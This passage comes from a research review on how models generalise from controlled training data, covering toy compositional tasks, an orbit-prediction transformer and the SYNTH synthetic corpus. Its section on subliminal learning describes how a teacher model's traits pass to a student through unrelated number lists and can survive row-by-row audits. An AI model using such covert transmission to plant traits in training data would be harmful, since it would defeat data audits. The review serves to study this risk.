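Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and Δ is the total variation distance, the biggest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of examples. Δ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In a test on an unseen pair of operations, Δ is 1, so the right-hand side is at least 2B, more than the largest possible error. The formula is therefore compatible with both perfect accuracy and complete failure. It explains why success is not guaranteed, but the evidence for failure comes entirely from the experiments.

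Models that had failed on a new pair quickly learned it when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data came from that pair. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch that slightly widens the range of data familiar to the models. The quick improvement could also mean that the models had already learned most of what they needed and lacked only evidence that the new pair was possible.

### How many combinations does a model need to see?

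The second reading is plausible because the training data in DataAlchemy contain so few combinations. In the shift-shift experiment, whenever the first instruction in the training data was a shift, the second was a rotation. A model that learned "after a shift, rotate" would make no mistakes in training, and nothing in the data would show that the second instruction could vary. Similarly, a model trained only on four-letter strings has no evidence that other lengths exist. When Zhao and colleagues packed the training text so that its effective length varied, the models performed better on new lengths.

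An earlier experiment with very similar tasks had the opposite result. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained models to apply five functions in a row to a string of six symbols. Each function replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed table. Each of the five positions had four possible functions plus the option of doing nothing, which makes 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. Models trained on 30 to 100 of these sequences, with intermediate results written out, handled all 3,125 almost perfectly.

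Models that saw only sequences with at most one active function did not learn to combine functions. Models that did not write out intermediate results failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its steps can reuse one copy of each function, while a model answering directly has to perform all five functions in a single pass through its layers and so may need a copy of the same function at several depths.

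In most of the experiments, each function appeared only in its own position in the sequence. Even with the steps, models did not generalise to functions in other positions unless the training data included examples of this, and then they generalised only partly.

The two studies used different models and operations, so the number of combinations may not be the only reason for their different results. But Ramesh and colleagues varied the training sequences within one set-up, and the outcome changed from failure to near-perfect success. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* supports the same explanation, finding that larger models and more data are enough for networks to handle new combinations, provided that the training data adequately cover the range of tasks. The collapse in DataAlchemy therefore seems to result more from training on very few patterns than from a general weakness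 of chain of thought.

### How much exposure does reinforcement learning need?

All of these models learned from worked examples, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models new skills or makes them more reliable at what they can already do. The question is hard to settle with web-trained models because nobody knows exactly what they could do before reinforcement learning.

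In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters on generated mathematics problems. A program generates a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turns it into a word problem about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if every step is also correct.

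Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which means the models became more reliable but did not solve problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts.

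On harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42% when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations. These had slightly more operations than the problems in the first stage of training, and the models could already solve some of them occasionally. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had included. Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the dispute, since studies that found no new skills had mostly tested subjects that pretraining already covered well.

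A second experiment tested how much of a setting a model must see in pretraining before reinforcement learning can build on it. Pretraining covered one setting thoroughly, with problems of up to 20 operations. It included only the simplest problems from a second setting, with two operations, in varying amounts. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, at all levels of difficulty. Models did not learn to solve problems in the second setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, but at 1% they learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

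This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model that always fails gets no useful signal. The 1% threshold may be specific to this set-up, and 1% of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens of very simple problems. The test was not out of distribution for the whole training process, because the reinforcement learning included hard problems from the second setting. It shows how much preparation the model needed from pretraining before it could learn from those problems.

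Some of that groundwork can come later, in a separate stage before reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues added a stage of ordinary next-token training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, keeping the total computing power the same. Combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also finds that reinforcement learning can take models beyond the length of their training problems. After training on problems that needed one to four steps along a chain of 12 items, its models solved problems that needed up to 11. This contrasts with the 0% scores in DataAlchemy, although the training problems here varied in length. Results on length may also depend partly on chance. Allen-Zhu left length out of his comparisons because results on it vary with a model's random starting point and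 the order of its training data.

### Do toy worlds predict large models?

The main objection to this work is that small models in artificial worlds may not behave like large models trained on human language. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke makes three criticisms of the DataAlchemy study. The first is that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, so its failures are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The second is that rotating letters is computation, because there is only one way to proceed, whereas reasoning models consider alternatives and often change direction with words like "wait". The third is that the study doesn't compare its models with people, who also do worse outside their own fields.

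The current version of the study partly addresses the point about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two models that had been pretrained on web text. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B both scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations, but only 8.5% and 0.01% respectively on new ones. Changing 5% of the tokens in a question reduced their scores to 32% and 10%.

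These results are weaker evidence about large models than they seem. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples of a narrow task. That much narrow training could teach any model to repeat a fixed pattern, whatever it could do before. The experiment shows that large models are still vulnerable to narrow training data, but a web-trained model in normal use has been trained on broad data.

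Goedecke's second point still holds, because nothing in DataAlchemy requires a model to try an approach and abandon it. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that their letters and operations may not capture the richness of natural language. The lack of a human comparison matters less, since it weakens the claim that the models' reasoning is a mirage but doesn't affect the measured drop in accuracy.

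Allen-Zhu defends toy worlds by comparing them to the frictionless planes of physics, which are unrealistic but make a law easier to see. He also argues that the realistic alternative, training on web data, is often worse. At the scale universities can afford, about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a different random start can change a benchmark score by 2 to 4 percentage points, as much as many reported improvements. Web-trained models of that size also fail very simple tests. In one, the prompt gave the birth years of three people and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The models' answers for the others' birth years were no better than guesses. Much smaller models learn to follow several such links in generated tasks, which makes differences between model designs visible.

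Some of Allen-Zhu's results on generated tasks carried over to models trained on real text. In the generated tasks, adding a small component that mixes information between neighbouring tokens improved several designs. It also helped some of the same designs in 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on such text, and early results from models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens, agree closely.

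This is good evidence that toy worlds can predict which of two designs will work better, but not direct evidence that they can predict how far a large model will generalise. If every design improves a great deal at a larger scale, their ranking can stay the same, but a claim such as "models cannot handle new combinations" would be wrong. Positive results about what small models can learn are arguably safer to extend to large models than negative ones. If a small model can learn a skill from limited data, a large model of the same type probably can too, but a small model's failure may only reflect its size or its few training patterns.

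### Does success in one test predict success in another?

A result that holds for larger models may still not hold for other kinds of distribution shift. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this on two families of web-trained models, OPT and OLMo2, with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples of a task that involves judging the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy on the original task and on seven test sets that differ from it in various ways.

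Scores on two test sets could rise together just because the model was getting better at the task overall. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each test score from the score on the original task, then checked whether the differences between actual and predicted scores rose and fell together. If a model had a general ability to cope with unfamiliar data, scoring above the prediction on one test set should usually go with scoring above it on the others.

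The correlations between test sets followed no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations did not become stronger in larger models. A model's scores could also differ widely between test sets. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model, fine-tuned on one dataset, scored 86.0% on a similar one and 49.7% on a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead, where guessing would give 50%.

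The experiments on rule-generated data are consistent with this. The models of Voigt and colleagues generalised to new behaviours but not to new structures, and those of Ramesh and colleagues generalised much better to new sequences than to functions in new positions. But Boglioni and colleagues studied only one task and could not rule out that some of the test sets were in their models' pretraining data. Running the same analysis on models trained from scratch on generated data would remove that doubt.

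## Does a model trained on simulated orbits learn the law of gravity?

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His rules predicted where a planet would be but did not explain why, and they applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of force that also covers falling objects.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that has learned to predict orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravity. The simulated orbits obey that law, but the training data doesn't include the law itself.

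### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They matched the shapes of the orbits to those of known planets around other stars, and gave the stars between half and five times the Sun's mass. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. For each system they recorded about 1,000 positions, either a week or six months apart.

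To turn positions into tokens, they divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins and represented each position as a pair of bin numbers. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position, using 109 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

The model predicted paths in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

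### The inductive bias probe

Accurate paths do not reveal how the model arrives at them. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at the model's inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to settle on when a few examples leave many patterns possible. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. Together they are called the state. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to explain a new quantity in terms of the state, and the inductive bias probe tests for this as follows:

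1. Invent a quantity that depends on the state in a simple way, such as a weighted sum of its six numbers.
2. Calculate this quantity at one point in each of 100 orbits, and fine-tune a copy of the model on these 100 examples.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity for other orbits.
4. Repeat with new quantities until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For each pair of test inputs, measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
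6. Do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the results.

For two inputs x and x′, the measure in step 5 is

similarity = − average over copies of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)²

The similarity score for two inputs is zero if every copy makes the same prediction for both, and negative otherwise. The orbit model often gave different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones. If it had relied on the state, pairs that were similar for the oracle would also have been similar for the model.

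The result depends partly on how the researchers describe the state. Two points on opposite sides of an orbit have very different positions and velocities but belong to the same ellipse. A model that stored the ellipse and the planet's place on it would have the same information as one that stored position and velocity, but could still do badly on weighted sums of positions and velocities.

### The wrong laws

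Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. The true force always points towards the Sun, but many of the model's predictions did not. An oracle given the true state and the same share of labels predicted the force well.

They then fine-tuned the model on thousands of solar systems to predict only the size of the force, and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time. The model's predictions gave a different formula for each of five samples, two of which appear here. The masses are m₁ and m₂, and r is the distance between the bodies.

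| Source of the formula | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Model's predictions, first sample | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Model's predictions, second sample | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |

The second formula does not include distance at all. If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, it is also practically a constant.

Vafa and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which they call a "galaxy". Each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The formulas more likely differ because the predictions follow no simple formula, so the search fits something different each time.

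The size of the force is also hard to work out from positions, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass but its path barely depends on that mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both paths carry information about the masses, but the fitted formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. Uncertainty about mass cannot explain the errors in the direction of the force.

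The group does not appear to have published a follow-up in 2026. That September, *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the senior author, Sendhil Mullainathan, still thought AI models could not infer general laws from sparse data.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the model's design caused the failure, and they changed three parts of it.

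The first change was to how the model represents space. With 7,000 bins, each bin starts with a random list of numbers, so the model initially has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues took the model that Vafa's group had released and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of each bin's numbers, to predict the bin's location. The R² was only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model needs precise locations for two bodies to calculate the distance between them, and it needs that distance to calculate the force.

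In a simpler test with waves along a line, the error of this internal map grew with the number of bins V and shrank with the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V¹·³³ / D¹·¹⁵

At this rate, doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large. Using fewer bins helped much more than using a larger network, but it also makes positions coarser. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

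This change caused small errors to build up when the model predicted many steps ahead from its own output, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With moderate noise, models that used plain coordinates beat the best models that used bins, whatever the amount of training data.

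Even so, these models did not represent force accurately. Models did so only after a third change, which reduced how much of the past they could see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes on models that saw either 100 past positions or only two, looking for the force and for measurements of the ellipse, such as its length and width.

| Positions visible to the model | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
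|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The distinction is a matter of degree, since each model also contains a fair approximation of the other's quantities.

The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. For short time steps of length Δt, Newtonian motion approximately satisfies

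next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model that is given only the current and previous positions has to compute something very close to the acceleration to predict the next position. Because all of Liu and colleagues' orbits had the same central mass, the acceleration depended on position alone. In the original data the stars had different masses, so two positions would not be enough to determine the third. The experiment shows that a transformer can represent the force when the task practically requires it, but not that the transformer discovered the law.

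The Keplerian model also made more accurate forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian model would do better far outside its training data, but they did not test this.

### Did the test erase the law?

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes Vafa and colleagues' result to the way they measured it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the orbit experiment without Liu and colleagues' changes. They applied a linear probe to a model with fixed parameters and tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. When they instead fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

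Internò and colleagues conclude that the model had represented the force and that fine-tuning destroyed this representation. Information about speed and distance was weaker inside the model after fine-tuning, but information about mass was not. They note that every star in their fine-tuning data had the same mass, which could have let the model learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

That explanation suits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the force formulas and the inductive bias probe, because Vafa and colleagues drew the data for both from many systems with different stars. The linear probe also recovered the law only approximately, with an average error of about 25%, and the formula fitted to its output contained a leftover term in addition to 1/r².

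The two groups also mean different things by "learning a law". A linear probe tests whether a quantity can be read from a model's activations, even if the model never uses it. Fine-tuning tests whether the model uses that quantity when learning a new task, but it can damage what the model had already learned. The force could well be readable from the orbit model's activations and still have little influence on how the model learns a new task.

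Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that better design helps with fine-tuning too. They kept the bins and fine-tuned several versions of the model on 25 labelled forces per orbit. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match. The ordinary model averaged 0.34. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal numbers should change as a planet moves, averaged 0.54. Each score comes from a single pretrained model, and even the best version's predictions are still far from reliable.

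Christou and colleagues also found that models with more accurate forecasts do not always follow the physics more closely. Training the model to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, cut its average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units over five training runs (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). But in the main comparison, angular momentum drifted more in the version with the most accurate positions than in a simpler version.

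### Is a force law the right thing to look for?

A model trained to predict positions does not need a force law if another method predicts them equally well. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, only the star's gravity affects each planet, so each planet follows an ellipse. The simulation calculated these paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Kepler's laws therefore fit every training example as well as Newton's law of gravity does. Planets that pulled strongly on one another would be a better test, because their paths would not be fixed ellipses and a model would need some equivalent of force to predict them.

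*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that a predictive model trained on simulated positions and velocities contained frequencies that varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. The model picked up this regularity without labels, but the regularity only describes the orbits and does not explain what causes them.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They took a model trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. The model seems to have kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost some other information about the board.

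The missing force law is therefore weak evidence that transformers cannot learn physical laws. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the study is only about whether models have made the step from prediction to understanding so far, not whether they can. The results are much stronger evidence that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model has learned the law. Newton's law also applies to situations that no list of past orbits contains, and a model that has learned only ellipses would have no basis for predicting those.

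Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, suggests treating understanding as a matter of degree. On his account, a system understands something about its subject if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. He argues that neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", meaning that it is spread over many locally reliable pieces and its terms do not match the subject's natural variables. The orbit model fits this description well.

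### Do the results apply to models that read text?

The orbit result applies to language models only to a limited extent, because the orbit model was trained only on positions, whereas a language model's training text includes Newton's law many times, along with explanations and worked examples. Freeborn leaves language models out of his account for a related reason. He thinks one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether that gives them any understanding of the world.

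Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from a simulated orbit, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the values were forces. The predictions were mostly poor across five solar systems, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

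These models could certainly have stated the law if asked, so they struggled only to recognise that it applied. The test was small, though, and newer models may do better. Language models have also done much better when explicitly asked to find a law and allowed to run experiments, as GPT-5 did with the altered laws in *NewtonBench*.

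## Can synthetic text replace web text without bringing the web back in?

Vafa and colleagues knew everything in their orbit model's training data, but the model could only continue orbits. A model has to read, explain and reason about many subjects to work out a withheld idea from written evidence, and models normally learn these skills from trillions of tokens of web text. One possible substitute is text that another language model, the teacher, writes from documents the researchers have chosen. The model trained on that text is called the student.

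In this pipeline, developers choose source documents, have the teacher model write explanations, questions and exercises from them, filter out bad results, and audit the finished corpus for anything that should not be there. Ideally, they could then tell from a short list of sources what the student model was trained on.

The idea of replacing web text with synthetic text became popular in 2023. According to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), by the company DatologyAI, TinyStories showed that small models could be trained from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, and Microsoft soon took the same approach with synthetic textbooks for its Phi models, though later Phi models went back to including more web text.

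### An encyclopedia rewritten 100 times

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that researchers at the company Pleias and several universities presented in September 2026. Its main sources are 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 50,000 of which Wikipedia's editors list as the most important. The other 8,698 cover law, medicine and chemistry. The developers added 3,727 pages from Wikibooks, mostly recipes and practical advice, and 130 documents on subjects such as recent events and AI research.

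Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote about 81,000 examples of the kinds of text the developers wanted. They fine-tuned smaller models on these examples, then used those models to write the corpus. One, based on Gemma 3 12B, generated questions from each source passage 100 times, following randomly drawn instructions about difficulty, language and type of reader. Another received a question, its source passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and wrote an answer with reasoning steps. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer every question. Other parts of the corpus cover arithmetic, editing, multiple-choice questions and creative writing.

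The developers trained four models from scratch on 50 to 200 billion tokens each, with no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The smallest has 56 million parameters, and the largest has 13 billion but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

The SYNTH models came within 4.7 percentage points of Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on about 36 trillion tokens, on 22 multiple-choice benchmarks and within 0.7 points on 8 open-ended ones. They did much worse on benchmarks that test broad knowledge of the kind found on the web. The developers also trained the 600-million-parameter design on two other bodies of text.

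| Training text | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The comparison is tilted in SYNTH's favour, because the other two models could not give valid multiple-choice answers until the developers fine-tuned them on conversations and exam questions, and that extra data contained no reasoning steps. Even so, English Wikipedia covers far more subjects than SYNTH's source articles, yet the model trained on it did little better than guessing. This suggests that much of the SYNTH model's ability comes from the questions, explanations and reasoning steps that the teachers generated from the articles. That complicates an OOD test, because the researchers chose the articles but not what the teachers generated from them.

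### Do the sources determine what the student can recall?

To test recall, the developers asked each model about the subjects of 500 source articles. A judge model split each reply into claims and checked whether the article supported each claim, contradicted it or did not settle it.

| Model | Training tokens | Correct, of claims the article settled | Correct, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
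| SYNTH, 600 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |

*It's All Training* concludes that SYNTH models lead on both measures at every size, but OLMoE, which trained on web text, was slightly ahead of the largest SYNTH model on the first measure, within the margin of error. The test also suits SYNTH, since every question is about one of SYNTH's source articles.

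A second test is more useful for judging control over the data. The developers asked about 600 subjects whose Wikipedia articles were not in the source collection. The largest SYNTH model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects in the collection. When it answered, 62% of the claims that could be judged true or false were correct, compared with 82% for subjects in the collection. OLMoE declined only 7% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 81%. The choice of sources therefore has a large effect on what a SYNTH model can recall.

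This control is incomplete, however. The developers searched all 77.9 million rows of SYNTH for the 600 article titles and found 298 of them, though some matches were accidental, such as the title "The 1". For the 302 titles that never appeared, the model still answered about a quarter of the time, and 55% of the claims that could be judged true or false were true. This does not prove a leak, because a name often reveals something about its subject, and the corpus may refer to the subject by another name.

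The developers argue that no passage from the 600 articles could have entered the corpus, because the software retrieved text only from the source collection. That rules out copying by the retrieval software, but the teachers could still have added facts they had learned from the web. Searching the source articles for the same titles would have helped to show which of the 298 came from Wikipedia's own cross-references and which came from the teachers.

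### What a web-trained teacher adds

Suppose researchers want to test whether a student can work out that continents move, so they remove every source document about continental drift. They then give the teacher an article about the coast of Brazil. The teacher might add a sentence about drift, which a search for the term would catch. But it might also write an exercise comparing the coasts of Brazil and West Africa, or suggest that their fossils are similar because the two were once joined. Each fact in the exercise could come from the sources, but the teacher would have selected those facts from thousands using a theory it learned from the web. If the student then inferred continental drift, the teacher's selection would have helped it do so.

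Teacher models often add material that their sources don't support. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters turned 1,000 web documents into other forms, such as questions and answers. A judge model rated 34.8% of the results as faithful to the source, and 57.0% contained answers that were wrong or that the source did not support. After reinforcement learning that rewarded faithfulness, 96.1% were rated faithful.

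The second figure may be too favourable, because the judge that produced it had also supplied the reward. In a separate check, the share of outputs in which more than 80% of the names matched the source rose only from 62% to 76%. Many unfaithful outputs are simply mistakes and bring in nothing from the web. But a 3.9% unfaithful share of a corpus the size of SYNTH would be about 3 million rows. Even if few of those rows contained web knowledge, they could matter, because Zhao and colleagues' letter-shifting models learned a new combination when it made up only about 0.015% of their fine-tuning data.

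DatologyAI ran into the same problem in an experiment on scarce data. It had Llama 3.1 8B continue partial web documents, then trained a small model on 10 billion tokens of real text and 10 billion of continuations. The model's average score was 46.2%, the same as with 20 billion tokens of real text and slightly better than the 45.5% from training twice on 10 billion real tokens. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* acknowledges that the continuations may contain "new knowledge" from Llama's own training, rather than only rearranging the original text.

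### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A careful reader could in principle spot all of these leaks, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind that no reader would notice, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Researchers use a prompt to tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists never mention cats, but a student model fine-tuned on them sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

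Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher's outputs on one subject could pick up the teacher's behaviour on other subjects when both came from the same pretrained model, but not when they came from different ones, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. According to their theory, if the two models begin with the same parameters, training the student to imitate the teacher on one subject moves its parameters in the teacher's direction, which can also change its behaviour on other subjects.

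Later results on transfer between unrelated models are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect from a million number lists generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Llama student trained on the lists named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80% for a Qwen student.

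*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the conditions for transfer more systematically, using small models that differed in their starting parameters, the order or content of their training data, their size or their architecture. Some transfer occurred in every case, so none of these has to be shared, but it was usually much weaker between different models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When starting parameters and data order both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

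The student's own training also mattered. In one set of experiments, students taken from step 2,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run acquired almost nothing, even from teachers with strong preferences.

SYNTH's students start from random parameters and have a different design from their teachers, so subliminal learning should be weak. This is a guess, because the experiments on it fine-tuned students that were already at least partly pretrained, and nobody has measured the effect after training on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's text. The effect could also be stronger than expected because SYNTH is mostly ordinary language, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites studies in which preferences passed between model families more easily through language than through numbers.

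A liking for cats is also very different from knowledge of a scientific theory. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on skills in the same way. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters, a skill that no model could have learned from the web. They then trained the student on the teacher's word lists and answers to unrelated questions. The student learned part of the skill, with an R² of 0.38 against the teacher's 0.92, but only when it trained on the probabilities the teacher gave its 32 most likely next tokens. Training on the text alone gave an R² of 0.

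Text alone raised the student's accuracy at counting letters, a skill it already had, from 27.3% to 59.8%, although a student from a different model family did not improve. A synthetic corpus normally contains only text, so a teacher that writes a withheld idea into an exercise seems a bigger danger than one that passes the idea on invisibly. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether facts can be passed on invisibly.

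### Rules, audits and a clean teacher

When a program generates text from rules, there is no teacher model to leak what it learned from the web. The experiments with grammars, letters and orbits all relied on this. SYNTH uses a similar method for arithmetic, putting new numbers into about 3,000 templates and recalculating the answers. However, nobody has a set of rules that can produce an encyclopedia.

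Researchers can also let the teacher write freely and then audit the results. The simplest audit searches for banned terms, much as SYNTH's developers searched for titles, but it would miss the exercise about the two coastlines. Checking rows one at a time can also miss patterns that exist only across the whole corpus. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's lists with random draws that preserved only how often each number appeared. No single list would have looked suspicious, yet 40 to 92% of the transfer survived in one family of models and 5 to 36% in another.

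A stricter audit specifies what the text may contain. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit of the fine-tuning data for TypewriterLM, a vintage model with a knowledge cutoff of 1913. Software accepted an answer only if all its words came from a passage of historical text or from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", with some allowance for different word forms and scanning errors. Any numbers also had to be in the passage. This is a strong defence against modern vocabulary, but it protects less against a revealing choice of facts. For example, an exercise about Brazil and West Africa would pass if the source passage mentioned both.

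In a talk called *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans, a co-author of the original study of subliminal learning, suggests replacing the teacher with a weaker model trained only on clean text, such as text from before 1900. This model would write the training data for a stronger one. It could make mistakes, but it could not pass on later knowledge that it had never encountered. If it did write down a withheld idea, it would have worked the idea out itself, so the discovery would be the teacher's and not the student's.

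Researchers have tried parts of this proposal separately. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can usefully write its own pretraining data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of web text, found pairs of related documents in that text, and taught the model to write the second document of a pair from the first. The model then generated 75 billion new tokens. A new model trained on both the real and synthetic text answered 2.3 percentage points more questions correctly than one trained only on repeated copies of the real text. Having 20 times as much real text would have added 5.5 points, so the synthetic text provided about 42% of that benefit.

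An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. With 50 billion tokens of source text, the synthetic error rate fell to 8.7%. The experiment shows that the method works, but because the source was web text, it doesn't show that the method can keep a corpus clean.

Luo and colleagues came closer to a teacher model free of modern web text, but only for fine-tuning, a stage at which other vintage models have relied on modern ones. They trained their pre-1913 model to write an instruction for each historical answer, and kept 287,860 of the resulting pairs. However, Claude Opus wrote the instructions in the 1,000 examples used to teach the model this task, and a modern model judged which pairs to keep.

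Nobody appears to have had a clean model write a pretraining corpus. There should be enough text to do so, since Luo and colleagues collected about 54 billion tokens from before 1914, slightly more than Yang and colleagues used in their larger experiment. The teacher may not need to be very large either. DatologyAI found little benefit from using models with more than 3 billion parameters to rewrite text, but its models had learned from the web, and a clean model of the same size might write much worse. The models that pair documents and judge the results would also have to be clean, or web knowledge could still influence which text the student is trained on.

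## What can a model infer once the direct evidence is removed from its training text?

Researchers who don't want to rely on a teacher model can make a filtered corpus by taking human writing and deleting whatever they want to test. However, the remaining text may still contain hints about the deleted material.

*Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (Oba, Oseki and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms "direct evidence" and "indirect evidence" from research on how children learn language and applies them to language models. Direct evidence for a grammatical pattern is text that contains the pattern, while indirect evidence is text from which a learner would have to infer it.

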